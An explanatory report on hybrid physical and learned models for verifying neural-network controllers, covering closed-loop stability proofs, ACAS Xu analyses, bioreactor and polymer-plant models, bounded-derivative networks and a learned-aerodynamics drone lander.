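# Hybrid physical and learned models as a basis for verifying learned controllers

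## What are hybrid models, and what does verifying a controller mean?

A hybrid model, or grey-box model, predicts the behavior of a physical system by combining known equations from physics or chemistry with a component fitted to data. Chemical engineers have built such models for decades, and robotics researchers now build them too. The models matter for safety because neural networks have begun to control machines that used to follow hand-written rules, and nobody can tell from a network's weights whether the machine will behave safely. With a hybrid model, an engineer can reason about the machine's behavior from the known equations and a statement of how wrong the fitted component can be.

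### A scooter as a control system

A self-balancing scooter such as the Segway illustrates the main terms. FBSwiki's *Balance systems*, a page from the companion site of a control textbook, describes it as a machine whose centre of mass sits above a pivot. Without control, it falls over. The scooter and its rider are the *plant*, the physical system under control. The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines what happens next. Here the state is roughly the tilt angle and how fast it is changing. The *controller*, or *policy*, is the rule that turns measurements into actions, in this case motor torque. A *learned controller* is one produced by training.

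Torque changes the tilt, sensors measure the new tilt, and the controller uses it to compute the next torque. Because the plant and controller affect each other, they form a *closed loop*. FBSwiki's *Introduction* calls the system open loop when this cycle is broken, for example when the motor replays a recorded sequence of torques. It also warns that feedback can cause instability when used badly. A scooter that corrects too hard will rock back and forth until it falls, even if each correction is in the right direction. So it isn't enough to check that each of the controller's outputs is sensible on its own.

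### Equations plus a learned part

To predict the scooter, an engineer might treat the rider as a mass m on a rigid rod of length L and write down the pendulum equation

m L² × (angular acceleration) = m g L sin θ + u − F

where θ is the tilt, g is gravity, u is the motor torque and F is friction. Most of this is school physics. The friction isn't, and neither is a rider who bends at the knees.

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write the general case as

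f̂(x, u) = f̂_n(x, u) + f̂_l(x, u)

Here x is the state, u is the action, and f̂(x, u) is the predicted state one time step later. Hats mark estimates, and f without a hat is the true dynamics. The *nominal model* f̂_n holds the prior knowledge, and f̂_l is the part to learn from data. The *residual* is the difference between what the plant does and what f̂_n predicts, and a *residual network* is a neural network trained to predict it. Training usually minimises the squared prediction error averaged over the recorded steps, and this averaging causes problems discussed later.

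The model is a white box, built only from scientific knowledge, if f̂_l is dropped, and a black box, built only from data, if f̂_n is set to zero. Most useful models lie between the two, and the control theorist Lennart Ljung named the shades in between. *A comprehensive hybrid first principles/machine learning modeling framework for complex industrial processes*, by Sun, Yang and colleagues, repeats his names, which run from off-white, for known equations with unknown parameters, through smoke-grey and steel-grey to slate-grey, for hybrids.

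Sun and colleagues also give an example of a process that physical equations can't fully describe. In zinc production, one step removes cobalt from solution by reacting it with zinc dust. Copper ions left over from an earlier step help by forming an alloy on which the cobalt can settle, but too much copper competes with the cobalt for the zinc dust and slows its removal. Chemists can write kinetics for the main reaction, but they only partly know the side reactions, which change with the composition of the ore. A white-box model of the tank would therefore leave a residual that includes the effects of these side reactions.

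### Three ways to attach the network

In the *parallel* arrangement, the engineer adds the network's output to the equations' prediction. *DNA* (2026), a paper on industrial digital twins, describes a crystallisation process in which a data-driven model estimates the error of the mechanistic model, and the corrected prediction feeds the controller. Mukherjee, Giridhar and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *On the Automatic Discovery of Optimal Hybrid First Principles*, say that engineers typically choose the parallel arrangement when the missing physics is separable from the equations. It also makes a proof simpler, because the error of the whole model equals the error in the network's correction.

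In the *serial* arrangement, the network supplies an unknown term inside the equations. Samadi and Schuppert (2026) use the standard example, a bioreactor, in *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Mass balances and reaction proportions are fixed equations, and a learned function μ(c, T) gives the cells' growth rate from concentrations c and temperature T. If X is the amount of biomass, growth contributes μX to its rate of change, so an error of δ in the learned rate causes an error of δX in the balance. A bound on the network's error therefore gives a bound on the model's error only if X is also bounded. The balances still hold however inaccurate μ is, and Mukherjee and colleagues report that serial hybrids have extrapolated better than parallel ones.

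Real models mix the two. *Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) uses one network to infer quantities that the equations don't supply, then feeds them to a second network that corrects the equations. An error analysis therefore has to include the effect of the first network's errors on the second network.

The remaining option is to use physics to restrict the form of the network itself. To model the scooter's friction, an engineer can have the network output a coefficient instead of F, force that coefficient to be positive in the last layer, and multiply it by the speed of tilting. Friction then opposes motion for every possible setting of the weights. Many researchers instead add a penalty during training for breaking a conservation law. This is weaker because it makes violations rarer in the training data but doesn't rule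 them out elsewhere.

Some restrictions are mathematical rather than physical. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. Schoellig and colleagues describe how to cap a network's constant by rescaling each layer's weight matrix during training. With common activation functions, the network's constant is at most the product of the matrices' norms, so three layers with norm 1.1 each give at most 1.331. The cap limits how abruptly a learned force can change between neighbouring states, but not how wrong the force can be.

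### A learned model is not a learned controller

A learned model takes a state and an action and returns a prediction, while a learned controller takes a state and returns an action. People probably confuse them because both may be neural networks with the same layout. An engineer can have either without the other. Model predictive control, which searches at every step for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, can use a learned model without a learned controller. Reinforcement learning can produce a controller by trial and error without an explicit model. Schoellig and colleagues list the built-in guarantees of this "model-free" reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic".

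Analysing a controller together with a good model tends to reveal the controller's faults. If the model is bad, the analysis concerns a machine that doesn't exist, and it may find no faults. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026), which works with a car's brake system, describes this problem in industry, where a mismatch between model and plant hides unsafe behaviour until integration or acceptance testing, when a fix costs orders of magnitude more.

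### The vocabulary of proofs

Proofs about closed loops use a few concepts that Schoellig and colleagues define. Here, zero is the state in which the machine should rest, and |x| is the distance of state x from zero.

A *Lyapunov function* V is an energy-like quantity, zero at rest and larger further away, that falls at every step:

V(x_next) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|)

where α is zero at zero and grows with distance. A marble in a bowl with friction is the usual picture. The method saves a great deal of work, since the engineer never has to compute where the machine goes. It is enough to check that one step from any state in the region lowers V.

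An *invariant set* S is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves:

if x_0 is in S, then x_k is in S for every later step k

If the invariant set S lies inside the limits the machine must stay within, a machine that starts in S remains safe. Being inside the limits at one moment is not enough, because a scooter may be within its permitted tilt but already falling too fast for the motor to catch it. Safety filters also rely on invariant sets, overriding a proposed action when it would take the machine out of the set.

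*Input-to-state stability* means that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations:

|x_k| ≤ β(|x_0|, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

The β term is the effect of the machine's starting state, and it fades to zero as k grows. The γ term doesn't fade as k grows, but it shrinks to zero as the disturbance does. Hybrid models affect the γ term because control theorists can count the model's error as a disturbance, alongside wind and bumps. This requires an *error bound*, a number that the error never exceeds in the *operating region*. The operating region is the set of states and actions for which they make the claim.

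### Four claims that sound alike

Verifying a controller can mean at least four things. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, illustrates most of them. Its designers compressed a large table of turn advisories into 45 small neural networks, which became a common test case for verification software.

One kind of claim concerns only the network. A typical property of ACAS Xu is that the network commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Such a property constrains a single evaluation of the network, not how the aircraft responds to the command or what the network advises a second later. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the ACAS Xu benchmark, with ten properties that make 186 separate checks, each limited to 116 seconds. Some of these checks originally took days.

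A claim about the model concerns how well f̂ matches f and doesn't involve the controller. In practice it is often an average error on test data. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, point out that models fitted this way describe a system well on average but don't bound how far the system can deviate from them. A scooter model with a tiny average error may still be badly wrong in a steep lean, where the rider needs it to be accurate.

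*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a controller running on a model as safe if the simulated loop reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states at each step, from every permitted starting state and under every permitted perturbation. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyzed ACAS Xu in a closed loop under generous assumptions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed commands immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. The search usually found near-collisions in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back toward that path.

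Bak and Tran did prove the system safe for part of the operating range. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the state rounded to a grid before the networks ran, they checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found all of them safe. The proof assumes ideal conditions, so it doesn't show that the system would stay safe with sensor noise, delay or an intruder that turns. A failure in ideal conditions is still evidence of a defect in the system, because none of those complications could have caused it.

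The claim that people usually want concerns the controller running on the real plant. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, ask how far results for a model transfer to a real robot. Their answer uses a model that predicts a set of possible outputs at each step instead of a single one. If the set always contains what the plant does, the model is *reachset-conformant*:

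outputs the plant can produce at step k ⊆ outputs the model allows at step k

If the model's reachable set doesn't overlap the unsafe region, the plant stays out of that region too. An overlap doesn't prove that the plant is unsafe, because the set may include states the plant can't reach.

Containment must hold for every run of the plant, but Liu and colleagues can test it only on a finite number of recorded runs. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore add a bound on the probability that an unseen run violates containment. Any claim about the real plant depends on at least one premise of this kind, which can't be established by algebra alone and needs support from measurement or physics.

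A *verification foothold* is a property of the closed loop on the real plant that someone can prove from known structure and a checkable statement about the learned part. A low test error does not meet this definition, and neither does a valid proof about a model that nobody has compared with the plant.

### A worked example in one dimension

Shrink the scooter's state to a single number x, the tilt in degrees, and suppose that from one step to the next

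x_next = 1.2x + u + r(x)

The numbers are invented. With no control and no residual, the tilt grows by a fifth each step, so one degree becomes about six after ten steps. The nominal model is 1.2x + u, and r(x) is the residual. Assume that |r(x)| ≤ 0.1. Now let the controller be u = −0.9x. Substituting gives the closed loop

x_next = 0.3x + r(x), and so |x_next| ≤ 0.3|x| + 0.1

Starting from one degree, the worst possible tilt runs 0.4, 0.22, 0.166, 0.150, 0.145 and levels off. Repeating the inequality k times and summing the geometric series gives

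|x_k| ≤ 0.3^k |x_0| + 0.1/0.7

which is input-to-state stability with every term explicit. The starting tilt fades, and what remains is 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143 degrees. The interval from −0.143 to 0.143 is an invariant set, since 0.3 × 0.143 + 0.1 is 0.143 again. And V = |x| works as a Lyapunov function outside that interval, because there each step brings the tilt closer to zero. Nobody can improve the figure without learning more about r: if the residual happens to be 0.1 everywhere, the scooter comes to rest at exactly 0.1/0.7.

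The four kinds of claim now come apart cleanly.

| Claim about | In the example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The controller alone | For every tilt x it returns −0.9x | Inspection of the rule |
| The model | The next tilt never differs from 1.2x + u by more than 0.1 | Physics or measurement |
| The controller on the nominal model | The tilt shrinks to zero | Algebra |
| The controller on the real plant | The tilt ends within about 0.143 of zero | Algebra and the 0.1 bound |

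"The tilt shrinks to zero" is a correct theorem about the nominal model and can be false of the scooter.

The factor 1.2, the effect of the action, and the control rule are known here. The proof assumes the bound of 0.1, exact sensors, and a motor that responds at once. It shows that the tilt settles to within 0.143 degrees if those assumptions hold, but it does not test them.

Suppose the bound on the model error r holds only for tilts up to one degree. A scooter that starts in that range has a tilt of at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 degrees one step later, so it never leaves the region where the bound applies. If the sum were more than one, the proof would fail, because the tilt could leave that region. If an engineer adds a residual network r̂(x) to the model, the bound has to cover the remaining error, r − r̂.

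The proof still works if a trained network π(x) replaces the hand-written rule −0.9x, provided that |1.2x + π(x)| ≤ 0.3|x| for every tilt up to one degree. This condition involves only the network and a known number, and verification software can check conditions of this kind. It requires the network to output exactly zero at zero tilt, which a trained network will rarely do, so the check needs some slack. Adding 0.02 to the right-hand side raises the final bound from 0.143 to 0.12/0.7, or about 0.171 degrees.

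## How do process engineers combine equations and neural networks?

Chemical engineers began putting neural networks inside process equations in the early 1990s. In *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) modeled a fed-batch bioreactor, a stirred tank where microbes grow while a pump adds sugar solution. An engineer can meter exactly how much sugar goes in, but the microbes' growth rate is much harder to predict because it depends on a metabolism that nobody can write down in full. So Psichogios and Ungar kept the equations for the tank and trained a network to supply the growth rate, which makes their model a serial hybrid.

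### The bioreactor

Three balance equations describe the tank. The notation is close to that of *A Hybrid Neural Model for the Optimization of Fed-Batch Fermentations*, by Costa, Henriques and colleagues, but we simplify the model by assuming that every gram of sugar consumed yields Y grams of cells.

dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

dS/dt = −μX/Y + (F/V)(S_F − S)

dV/dt = F

X and S are the concentrations of cells and sugar, V is the volume of liquid, F is the feed flow, and S_F is the concentration of sugar in the feed. The growth rate μ comes from the network. The term −(F/V)X accounts for dilution, since adding liquid lowers the concentration of cells already in the tank.

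To count grams instead of concentrations, look at how VX and VS change. The dilution terms cancel, and what remains is

d(VX)/dt = μVX

d(VS)/dt = F S_F − μVX/Y

Now divide the first line by Y and add it to the second. The growth terms cancel too:

d(VS + VX/Y)/dt = F S_F

The sugar in the tank, plus the sugar already turned into cells, rises exactly as fast as the pump adds sugar. The growth rate has dropped out of the equation. The network can output 0.2, 50 or −3, and the model still accounts for every gram. (The yield Y remains an assumption about the microbes. If it drifts in the real tank, the sum stays exact in the model and stops matching reality.)

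A prediction can satisfy the balance and still be wrong. Suppose a tank with the pump off starts with 0.2 grams of cells and 100 grams of sugar per litre, the starting values Costa and colleagues use. Suppose also that Y is 0.5, the true growth rate is 0.20 per hour, and the network returns 0.22. After 20 hours, the real tank holds 10.9 grams of cells and 78.6 grams of sugar per litre, while the model predicts 16.3 and 67.8. Both pairs satisfy the balance, with S + X/Y equal to 100.4, but the 10% error in the growth rate has produced an error of almost 50% in the biomass.

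Costa and colleagues simulated an ethanol fermentation in which the real growth rate was 10% higher than the model's. When they computed the whole feeding schedule in advance from the model, it supplied too little sugar, and the batch ended with less ethanol than it could have made. Re-fitting the network every 15 minutes from the latest measurements brought the result close to the optimum. Each fit was quick because the weights enter the network linearly, which makes it a least-squares problem. Re-fitting complicates verification, however, because a theorem about one set of weights concerns a network that is replaced 15 minutes later. The sugar balance still holds after each update because it doesn't depend on the weights.

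How much the balances guarantee also depends on how the engineer connects the network. Costa and colleagues' general design uses separate networks for growth, sugar consumption and ethanol formation. Dilution is still exact, but the design doesn't link growth to sugar consumption, so the model can predict that cells grow without consuming sugar.

The balances also don't keep every concentration positive. The biomass concentration X can't become negative, because every term in its equation contains X and its rate of change is therefore zero when X is zero. For a product such as penicillin, the equation is dP/dt = πX − (F/V)P, where π is the production rate. At P = 0 only πX remains, so P falls below zero if the network outputs a negative π. In *Merging Machine Learning with Mechanistic Models*, Bradley and Boukouvala trained a hybrid on nine simulated penicillin batches and then tested it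 with more initial biomass and a richer feed. When they computed the rates first and fitted the network to them afterwards, the model predicted negative penicillin concentrations in the opening hours. Fitting the rates and the network together made the violation smaller but did not remove it. An engineer who knows that the reaction can't run backwards can prevent negative predictions by forcing the network's output to be positive, as with the scooter's friction coefficient.

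### Data needs and extrapolation

Psichogios and Ungar reported that their hybrid needed significantly fewer training examples than a pure network and interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, found much the same for penicillin with a more elaborate design. They added a network's correction to a simple textbook formula for the reaction rates, then passed the corrected rates to the mass balances. They used a radial basis function network, in which each unit responds to inputs near its own centre. With the usual bell-shaped units, the correction approaches zero far from the training data, so the model uses nearly the same rates as the formula. This is a sensible way for a learned part to fail, but the model is then only as good as the formula.

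*A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) uses a small example to show why hybrid models can need less data. Suppose an output depends on three inputs, and an engineer wants to test every combination of a high and a low value for each. This takes 2³ = 8 experiments. If the effect of the third input is already known from chemistry, say as a factor x₃/(x₃ + p), the network only has to learn a function of the other two, and 2² = 4 experiments are enough. The model can also extrapolate in x₃ as long as the assumed mechanism governs the process, but it has no such advantage in x₁ and x₂. An engineer therefore has to check which inputs the equations cover before expecting a hybrid model to extrapolate better.

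Parallel hybrids have extrapolated less well than serial ones for the same reason, since their correction comes from a network trained on a limited range of data. A hybrid with wrong physics can also perform worse than a model with no physics. Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend starting with only the knowledge the engineer is certain of, then adding the rest piece by piece and checking each time whether predictions improve.

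The early evidence for hybrid models is weaker than its influence suggests. *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (Agharafeie, Ramos and colleagues, 2023), a review of 185 publications, points out that both pioneering studies used synthetic data. A simulated reactor obeys its own balance equations perfectly, which favours a model containing the same equations. The review also notes that in a 1992 result that people often leave out, an extended Kalman filter, which corrects a model's estimates with each new measurement, did better than the hybrid where a detailed mechanistic model existed. The network helped when the mechanistic model was incomplete or unreliable.

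A group led by Schubert soon worked with a real baker's yeast process. According to Agharafeie and colleagues, the group was the first to argue that the network's reliability has to be monitored outside its training range. It used hand-written rules to decide in which conditions the network's predictions were reliable.

More recent results agree with the early ones. Rebello, Nogueira and Knuutila (2026) built established viscosity formulas into a neural network and cut its extrapolation errors by orders of magnitude compared with unconstrained networks. Establishing an error bound would still require a separate argument.

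### Pavilion bounds the gain

Fermentation researchers mostly wanted to predict concentrations, while engineers in refineries and polymer plants argued about *gain*, which is how much, and in which direction, an output changes when an input changes. These plants commonly use model predictive control, in which an optimiser uses a model of the plant to find a sequence of actions. The controller carries out only the first action, and the optimiser searches again at the next sample. If the model has the wrong gain, the optimiser will choose an action of the wrong size or in the wrong direction.

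*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control* (Piche, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) describes a commercial design from Pavilion Technologies, a software company in Austin. Most controllers of the time used linear models, which have one fixed gain, but a polymer plant makes many grades of product, and its gains change from grade to grade. To learn a full nonlinear model, an engineer would have to deliberately disturb the plant at many operating points, which plant managers rarely allow. They do have years of stored records, which show where the plant settled under many conditions but little about how it got there, because a controller was acting the whole time.

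Piche and colleagues divided the model accordingly. They trained a network on the records to predict the steady output for each input, and fitted a linear model to a plant test at a single operating point to describe the movement over time. Leaving out the delay, the linear part is

y_t = −a₁y_{t−1} − a₂y_{t−2} + b₁u_{t−1} + b₂u_{t−2}

If the input u stays constant and the output settles, it settles at u times (b₁ + b₂)/(1 + a₁ + a₂). This fraction is the model's gain. The software rescales b₁ and b₂ so that the gain equals the slope of the network's curve. It does this for the slope where the plant is now and the slope where it should end up, and interpolates linearly between the two.

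The coefficients a₁ and a₂ never change. They determine whether the model's output settles under a constant input and how quickly, so a badly trained network can make the model settle at the wrong value but can't make it oscillate forever. This structural guarantee about the model comes from the engineer's decision to treat the dynamics as linear, not from conservation of mass, and the plant itself may be nonlinear.

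The user can also put limits on the two slopes. If the limits are 0.2 and 2 and the network's slope is −0.3, the controller uses 0.2. Piche and colleagues say the limits mattered for acceptance, because engineers accustomed to linear models could start with tight limits and relax them gradually.

Their main example was a polyethylene reactor at Chevron's plant in Cedar Bayou, Texas, which made 230,000 tons a year. It had seven inputs and five outputs, and some of the gains varied by a factor of ten or more over the operating region. The plant changed grade every few days and produced off-grade polymer for the several hours each change took. The engineers ran no new plant tests. They trained the network on two years of records and took the dynamics from those records and their knowledge of the process. With the new controller, the average time to change grade fell by half, as did the variance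 of the melt index, a measure of how easily the molten plastic flows. Unscheduled shutdowns stopped. The controller had been running for two years when they wrote, and Pavilion counted 50 other applications.

These are good results from a real plant, although halving the variance cuts the typical deviation by only about 29%. They come from a vendor's before-and-after comparison, and an operator can't infer from two years without a shutdown what the controller would do in a state the reactor never entered.

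### AspenTech replies

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (2003) lists ten reasons for keeping neural networks out of any controller that directly affects a plant. Turner and Guiver, who wrote it, were engineers at AspenTech, which sold competing control software. Some of the reasons are rhetoric, but the arguments about gain are mathematical and mostly correct.

Networks then were usually built from tanh units, which flatten out away from their centres, so the gain of the whole network approaches zero far from the data. The slope of tanh x is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.00018 at x = 5. To raise the output by 0.01 from there, a controller that relies on this slope will compute an input change of about 55. More training doesn't help, because the flat regions are part of the function's shape.

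The gain can also have the wrong sign. A network's slope is a sum of positive and negative contributions from its units, and between data points the negative ones may outweigh the positive ones even where the process always responds positively. Turner and Guiver point out that a valve would then close when it should open. Pavilion had a training method, developed by Eric Hartman, that penalised wrong gains, but Turner and Guiver object that it checks only a tiny sample of the possible inputs and guarantees nothing about the rest. They also object to a Pavilion patent by Greg Martin, one of Piche's co-authors, which puts hard limits on the gain and switches to another model where the network would extrapolate. They think a component that needs so much protection shouldn't be in the loop.

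Their alternative starts from the slope. An ordinary network gives no control over its derivative, so they took a tanh network as the derivative and integrated it. The integral of tanh x is log(cosh x), and their example of a single unit is

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x, with slope tanh x + 1.1

Since tanh x lies strictly between −1 and 1, the slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1 for every x, including values no one has measured. The curve approaches a straight line of slope 2.1 for large positive x and one of slope 0.1 for large negative x. The same 0.01 increase in output now requires an input change of at most 0.1.

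With many units the argument still works. In a simplified version with one input,

y = cx + Σ a_j log(cosh(w_j x + b_j))

has the slope c + Σ a_j w_j tanh(w_j x + b_j), which can't leave the interval from c − Σ|a_j w_j| to c + Σ|a_j w_j|. Suppose c = 1 and there are two units with a₁w₁ = 0.5 and a₂w₂ = −0.3. The slope is then between 0.2 and 1.8 everywhere. Checking this takes a few additions on the weights and no test data, and the training software can impose it as a constraint. The interval may be wider than the slope's true range, so the check errs on the safe side. Turner and Guiver called the design a *bounded derivative network*.

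Pavilion's limits and Turner and Guiver's bounded derivative network both stop the controller from using an absurd gain. Pavilion's limit replaces the slope without changing the network's curve, so the gain in use may contradict the predicted outputs. Turner and Guiver's design is better on this point because the gain is the slope of the network's predictions, so the two always agree.

Their fifth objection is harder to overcome, and it also applies to their own network. Suppose a plant has two inputs and two outputs, with gains of 1 and 1 for the first output and 1 and 1.01 for the second. All four gains are positive and moderate, but the two inputs have nearly the same effects, so raising the second output by 1 while holding the first constant requires changing the inputs by −100 and +100. Limits on each gain separately don't exclude this combination of gains. A later patent, *Apparatus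 and Methods to Build a Reliable Deep Learning Controller*, includes constraints on the ratios of gains and on linear combinations of them, which can address the problem if the engineer knows which ratios to require.

Turner and Guiver also had a commercial interest, because the network was the core of Aspen Apollo, which they describe as the world's only truly universal nonlinear controller. They mention more than 30 polymer applications and a polyethylene plant run by SABIC in Gelsenkirchen, but the grade transitions they show from that plant are simulated, and SABIC's endorsement contains no figures. Neither company's paper compares the two products on the same reactor. Anyone can check the slope bound in a minute, but readers have to rely on the vendors for the performance claims.

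### The right sign is not enough

A correct gain sign doesn't prove that the closed loop is stable. Take a plant whose output settles within one step. Its true gain is g_p and the model's gain is g_m. If the output is off target by e, the controller changes the input by e/g_m, which according to the model will remove the error entirely. The plant's output actually moves by g_p e/g_m, so

e_next = (1 − g_p/g_m) e

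If the gains have opposite signs, the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and the error grows at every step, as with Turner and Guiver's closing valve. The error can also grow when both gains are positive. If the true gain is 1.2 and the model's is 0.5, the factor is −1.4, and an error of 1 becomes −1.4, then 1.96, then −2.74. The controller corrects in the right direction each time but overshoots by a growing amount. For the error to shrink, the model's gain must have the same sign as the true gain and be more than half its size. Keeping both gains between 0.1 and 2.1 doesn't guarantee this, because the true gain could still be as much as 21 times the model's.

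Delay makes the condition stricter. If the controller receives each output one step late, the error shrinks only if g_p/g_m is below 1, so a model gain that is even slightly too small destabilises the loop. In practice engineers slow the controller down to leave a margin, but they still need a bound on the gain error, which a sign constraint doesn't provide. Published stability theory also requires more than the gain's sign. *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods* (Wu, Christofides and colleagues, 2024) bases its closed-loop analysis on the learned model's generalization error, which is its error on data outside the training set.

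In some plants, guaranteeing the sign of a gain would be wrong because the sign changes within the operating range. The chemical company Dow makes ethylene oxide over a silver catalyst and adds a chlorine compound to make the reaction more selective. Too little or too much chlorine lowers the selectivity, so the gain from chlorine to selectivity is positive below the peak and negative above it. A network that could only slope upward would have the wrong sign above the peak. The plant is most profitable at the peak, which moves with the production rate and the age of the catalyst. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for a Process with Steady-State Gain Inversion* (2020), a conference abstract on Dow's controller, warns that the loop becomes unstable when the model's gain and the plant's gain have opposite signs.

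Dow stopped using the measured selectivity directly as feedback, because the same selectivity can occur on either side of the peak. Instead, the controller receives an occasional estimate of where the peak is and uses it to correct the model. The controller went into service in October 2018 and raised average selectivity by 0.5 to 1 percent. Gain constraints, like mass balances, express knowledge about the process, and an engineer has to check that they are true before forcing the network to satisfy them.

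### Hybrid models in plants today

Dow, writing as a plant operator, also gave one of the more detailed accounts of a bounded derivative network in closed loop. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of an Industrial Polymerization Process* (2014) describes seven reactors in series, where an effect on product quality may take two to seven days to appear and gains vary by a factor of up to 20. Dow already had a validated model of the reaction kinetics, but the commercial controller required a bounded derivative network. The engineers therefore ran the kinetic model about 50,000 times across the operating region, fitted networks to the results, and tuned them against plant data. They then checked that the networks' slopes had the same signs as the kinetic model's over the whole operating range. The controller had been in continuous use since October 2012.

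Unlike the bioreactor hybrid, the model that the controller uses here contains no balance equation. Physics enters only through the training data and the check on the slopes. The evidence for the model is a comparison with a trusted model, followed by two years of operation. Such evidence satisfies plant managers and is much stronger than a low test error, but it doesn't prove stability.

Hybrid models seem to be used fairly rarely in predictive control. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, found comparatively little published work on this use and a "dearth of industrial or experimental implementations". They say most successful predictive controllers and optimisers that use nonlinear models still rely on mechanistic ones. Xiao and Wu (2025), in *Machine Learning in Model Predictive Control of Chemical Processes*, are more optimistic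 about applications to crystallisation, reactors and methane reforming. But they say it is still difficult in industry to get enough data, fit the learned model into existing control systems, and analyse a black-box network in depth. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling in the Era of AI-Driven Industrial Automation and Optimization*, argue that first-principles models remain essential for critical work, with learned components built around them.

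Where hybrid models are in regular use, a person often reviews their predictions before anything changes in the plant. *From Insight to Action* (Castillo, 2026) describes three examples from Dow. One model tracks how fast a catalyst is losing activity, another forecasts a month ahead how much dirt will build up in the heat exchangers of an ethylene oxide plant, and the third estimates the remaining life of pollutant scrubbers. All three inform maintenance decisions. If the heat exchanger forecast is wrong, workers clean the equipment too early or too late, whereas a wrong gain in a control loop affects the plant at the next sample, before anyone has checked it.

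Learned models are used in control loops as *soft sensors*, which estimate a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure, such as a laboratory result that arrives once a shift. Lawrence and colleagues describe the usual process, in which engineers try a linear model first and move to something more complex only if it fails. They test the model on stored data, then run it in the plant's control system for a while and compare its estimates with the laboratory's. They let a controller use the estimates only after these have been consistently reasonable, and then hand the application over to the panel operator. The model still needs maintenance because its accuracy decays as the plant changes, and the most popular remedy is to adjust its output toward the latest laboratory values.

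*A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) gives operators a reason to ask for more than good predictions. It examines real-time optimization, in which software uses a model to choose the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. Dow, where Bindlish works, funded the study. Dake and colleagues simulated a vinyl acetate plant with a single most profitable operating point, and trained hybrid models that combined exact mass balances with neural networks for the rates of two reactions. The conditions were easy for the hybrids because the training data covered the whole region that the optimizer would search, so the models never had to extrapolate, and in most runs the data contained no noise.

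The hybrids predicted concentrations on unseen runs to within about 2%, and 20 networks trained from different random starts gave nearly identical predictions, so a practitioner would have approved any of them. But the reaction rates inside the models were wrong, and the optimiser found several supposed best operating points, although the plant has only one. In the worst case, following a hybrid's advice cost just over 30% of the attainable profit. With pure black-box models, the loss was more than 50%, so the mass balances helped, but the hybrids' advice was still far from reliable.

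Inaccurate slopes are probably the cause again. An optimiser moves in the direction in which the model predicts that profit will increase, and a model can have accurate values but inaccurate slopes. For example, adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a curve changes its height by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 1. Concentrations depend on the accumulated effect of the rates, so quite different rate functions can fit them almost equally well. When Dake and colleagues trained the same networks directly on the reaction rates, which a real plant doesn't measure, the loss of profit was negligible. When they then continued training those networks on concentrations, the networks usually drifted away from the correct rates. The data and the network's capacity were therefore adequate, but nothing in the training procedure favoured the correct rates.

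A control experiment shows how much correct equations help. Given the true algebraic form of the rate laws and about 0.25% of the data, with 1% noise, ordinary parameter fitting lost only 1.28% of the profit. Engineers use neural networks because few plants have rate laws known this well.

These results all come from simulation, and a poor operating point costs money but isn't necessarily dangerous. Dake and colleagues still want vendors to show that a model recovers the known optimum of a benchmark like theirs before anyone tests it on a plant. As possible remedies, they propose forcing the learned rates to rise or fall consistently with inputs such as temperature and limiting how sharply the networks' outputs can curve, but they have not yet tried either.

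## What has been proved about drones with learned aerodynamics?

Researchers have published stability theorems for drones with learned aerodynamics, alongside test flights. The best-known example is about landing. Close to the ground, the air pushed down by the rotors gives the drone extra lift, which standard formulas describe only for steady airflow. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the missing force and subtracted the prediction in the controller. They proved that the drone stays close to its planned path, but the proof relies on a number that they never measured.

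### The force that the equations leave out

Newton's second law for the drone's position is

m v̇ = m g + R f_u + f_a

Here m is the mass, v the velocity, v̇ the acceleration and g gravity. The rotors produce the thrust f_u along the drone's own vertical axis, and the attitude matrix R converts it to world coordinates. The remaining force f_a is the residual. A second equation, for rotation, contains an unknown torque, which Shi and colleagues assume is bounded because a landing drone rotates little.

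No sensor on the drone measures f_a, but the other terms are available, so

f_a = m v̇ − m g − R f_u

An expert pilot flew a 1.47 kg drone for 350 seconds while cameras tracked it. The first 250 seconds covered heights from 5 cm to 1.5 m, and the rest was random movement in all directions. The thrust values came from a bench test of the rotors, so any error in that test also ends up in the force f_a. The network learned from this one flight to predict f_a using height, velocity, attitude and motor commands. Its predictions matched hovering data much better than the textbook ground-effect formula did.

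### Subtracting the prediction

The controller combines the position error p̃ and its rate of change into one quantity:

s = dp̃/dt + Λp̃

Λ is a matrix of positive gains. Whenever s is zero, the position error decays exponentially, so the controller only has to keep s small. It asks the rotors for the force

f_d = m v̇_r − K_v s − m g − f̂_a

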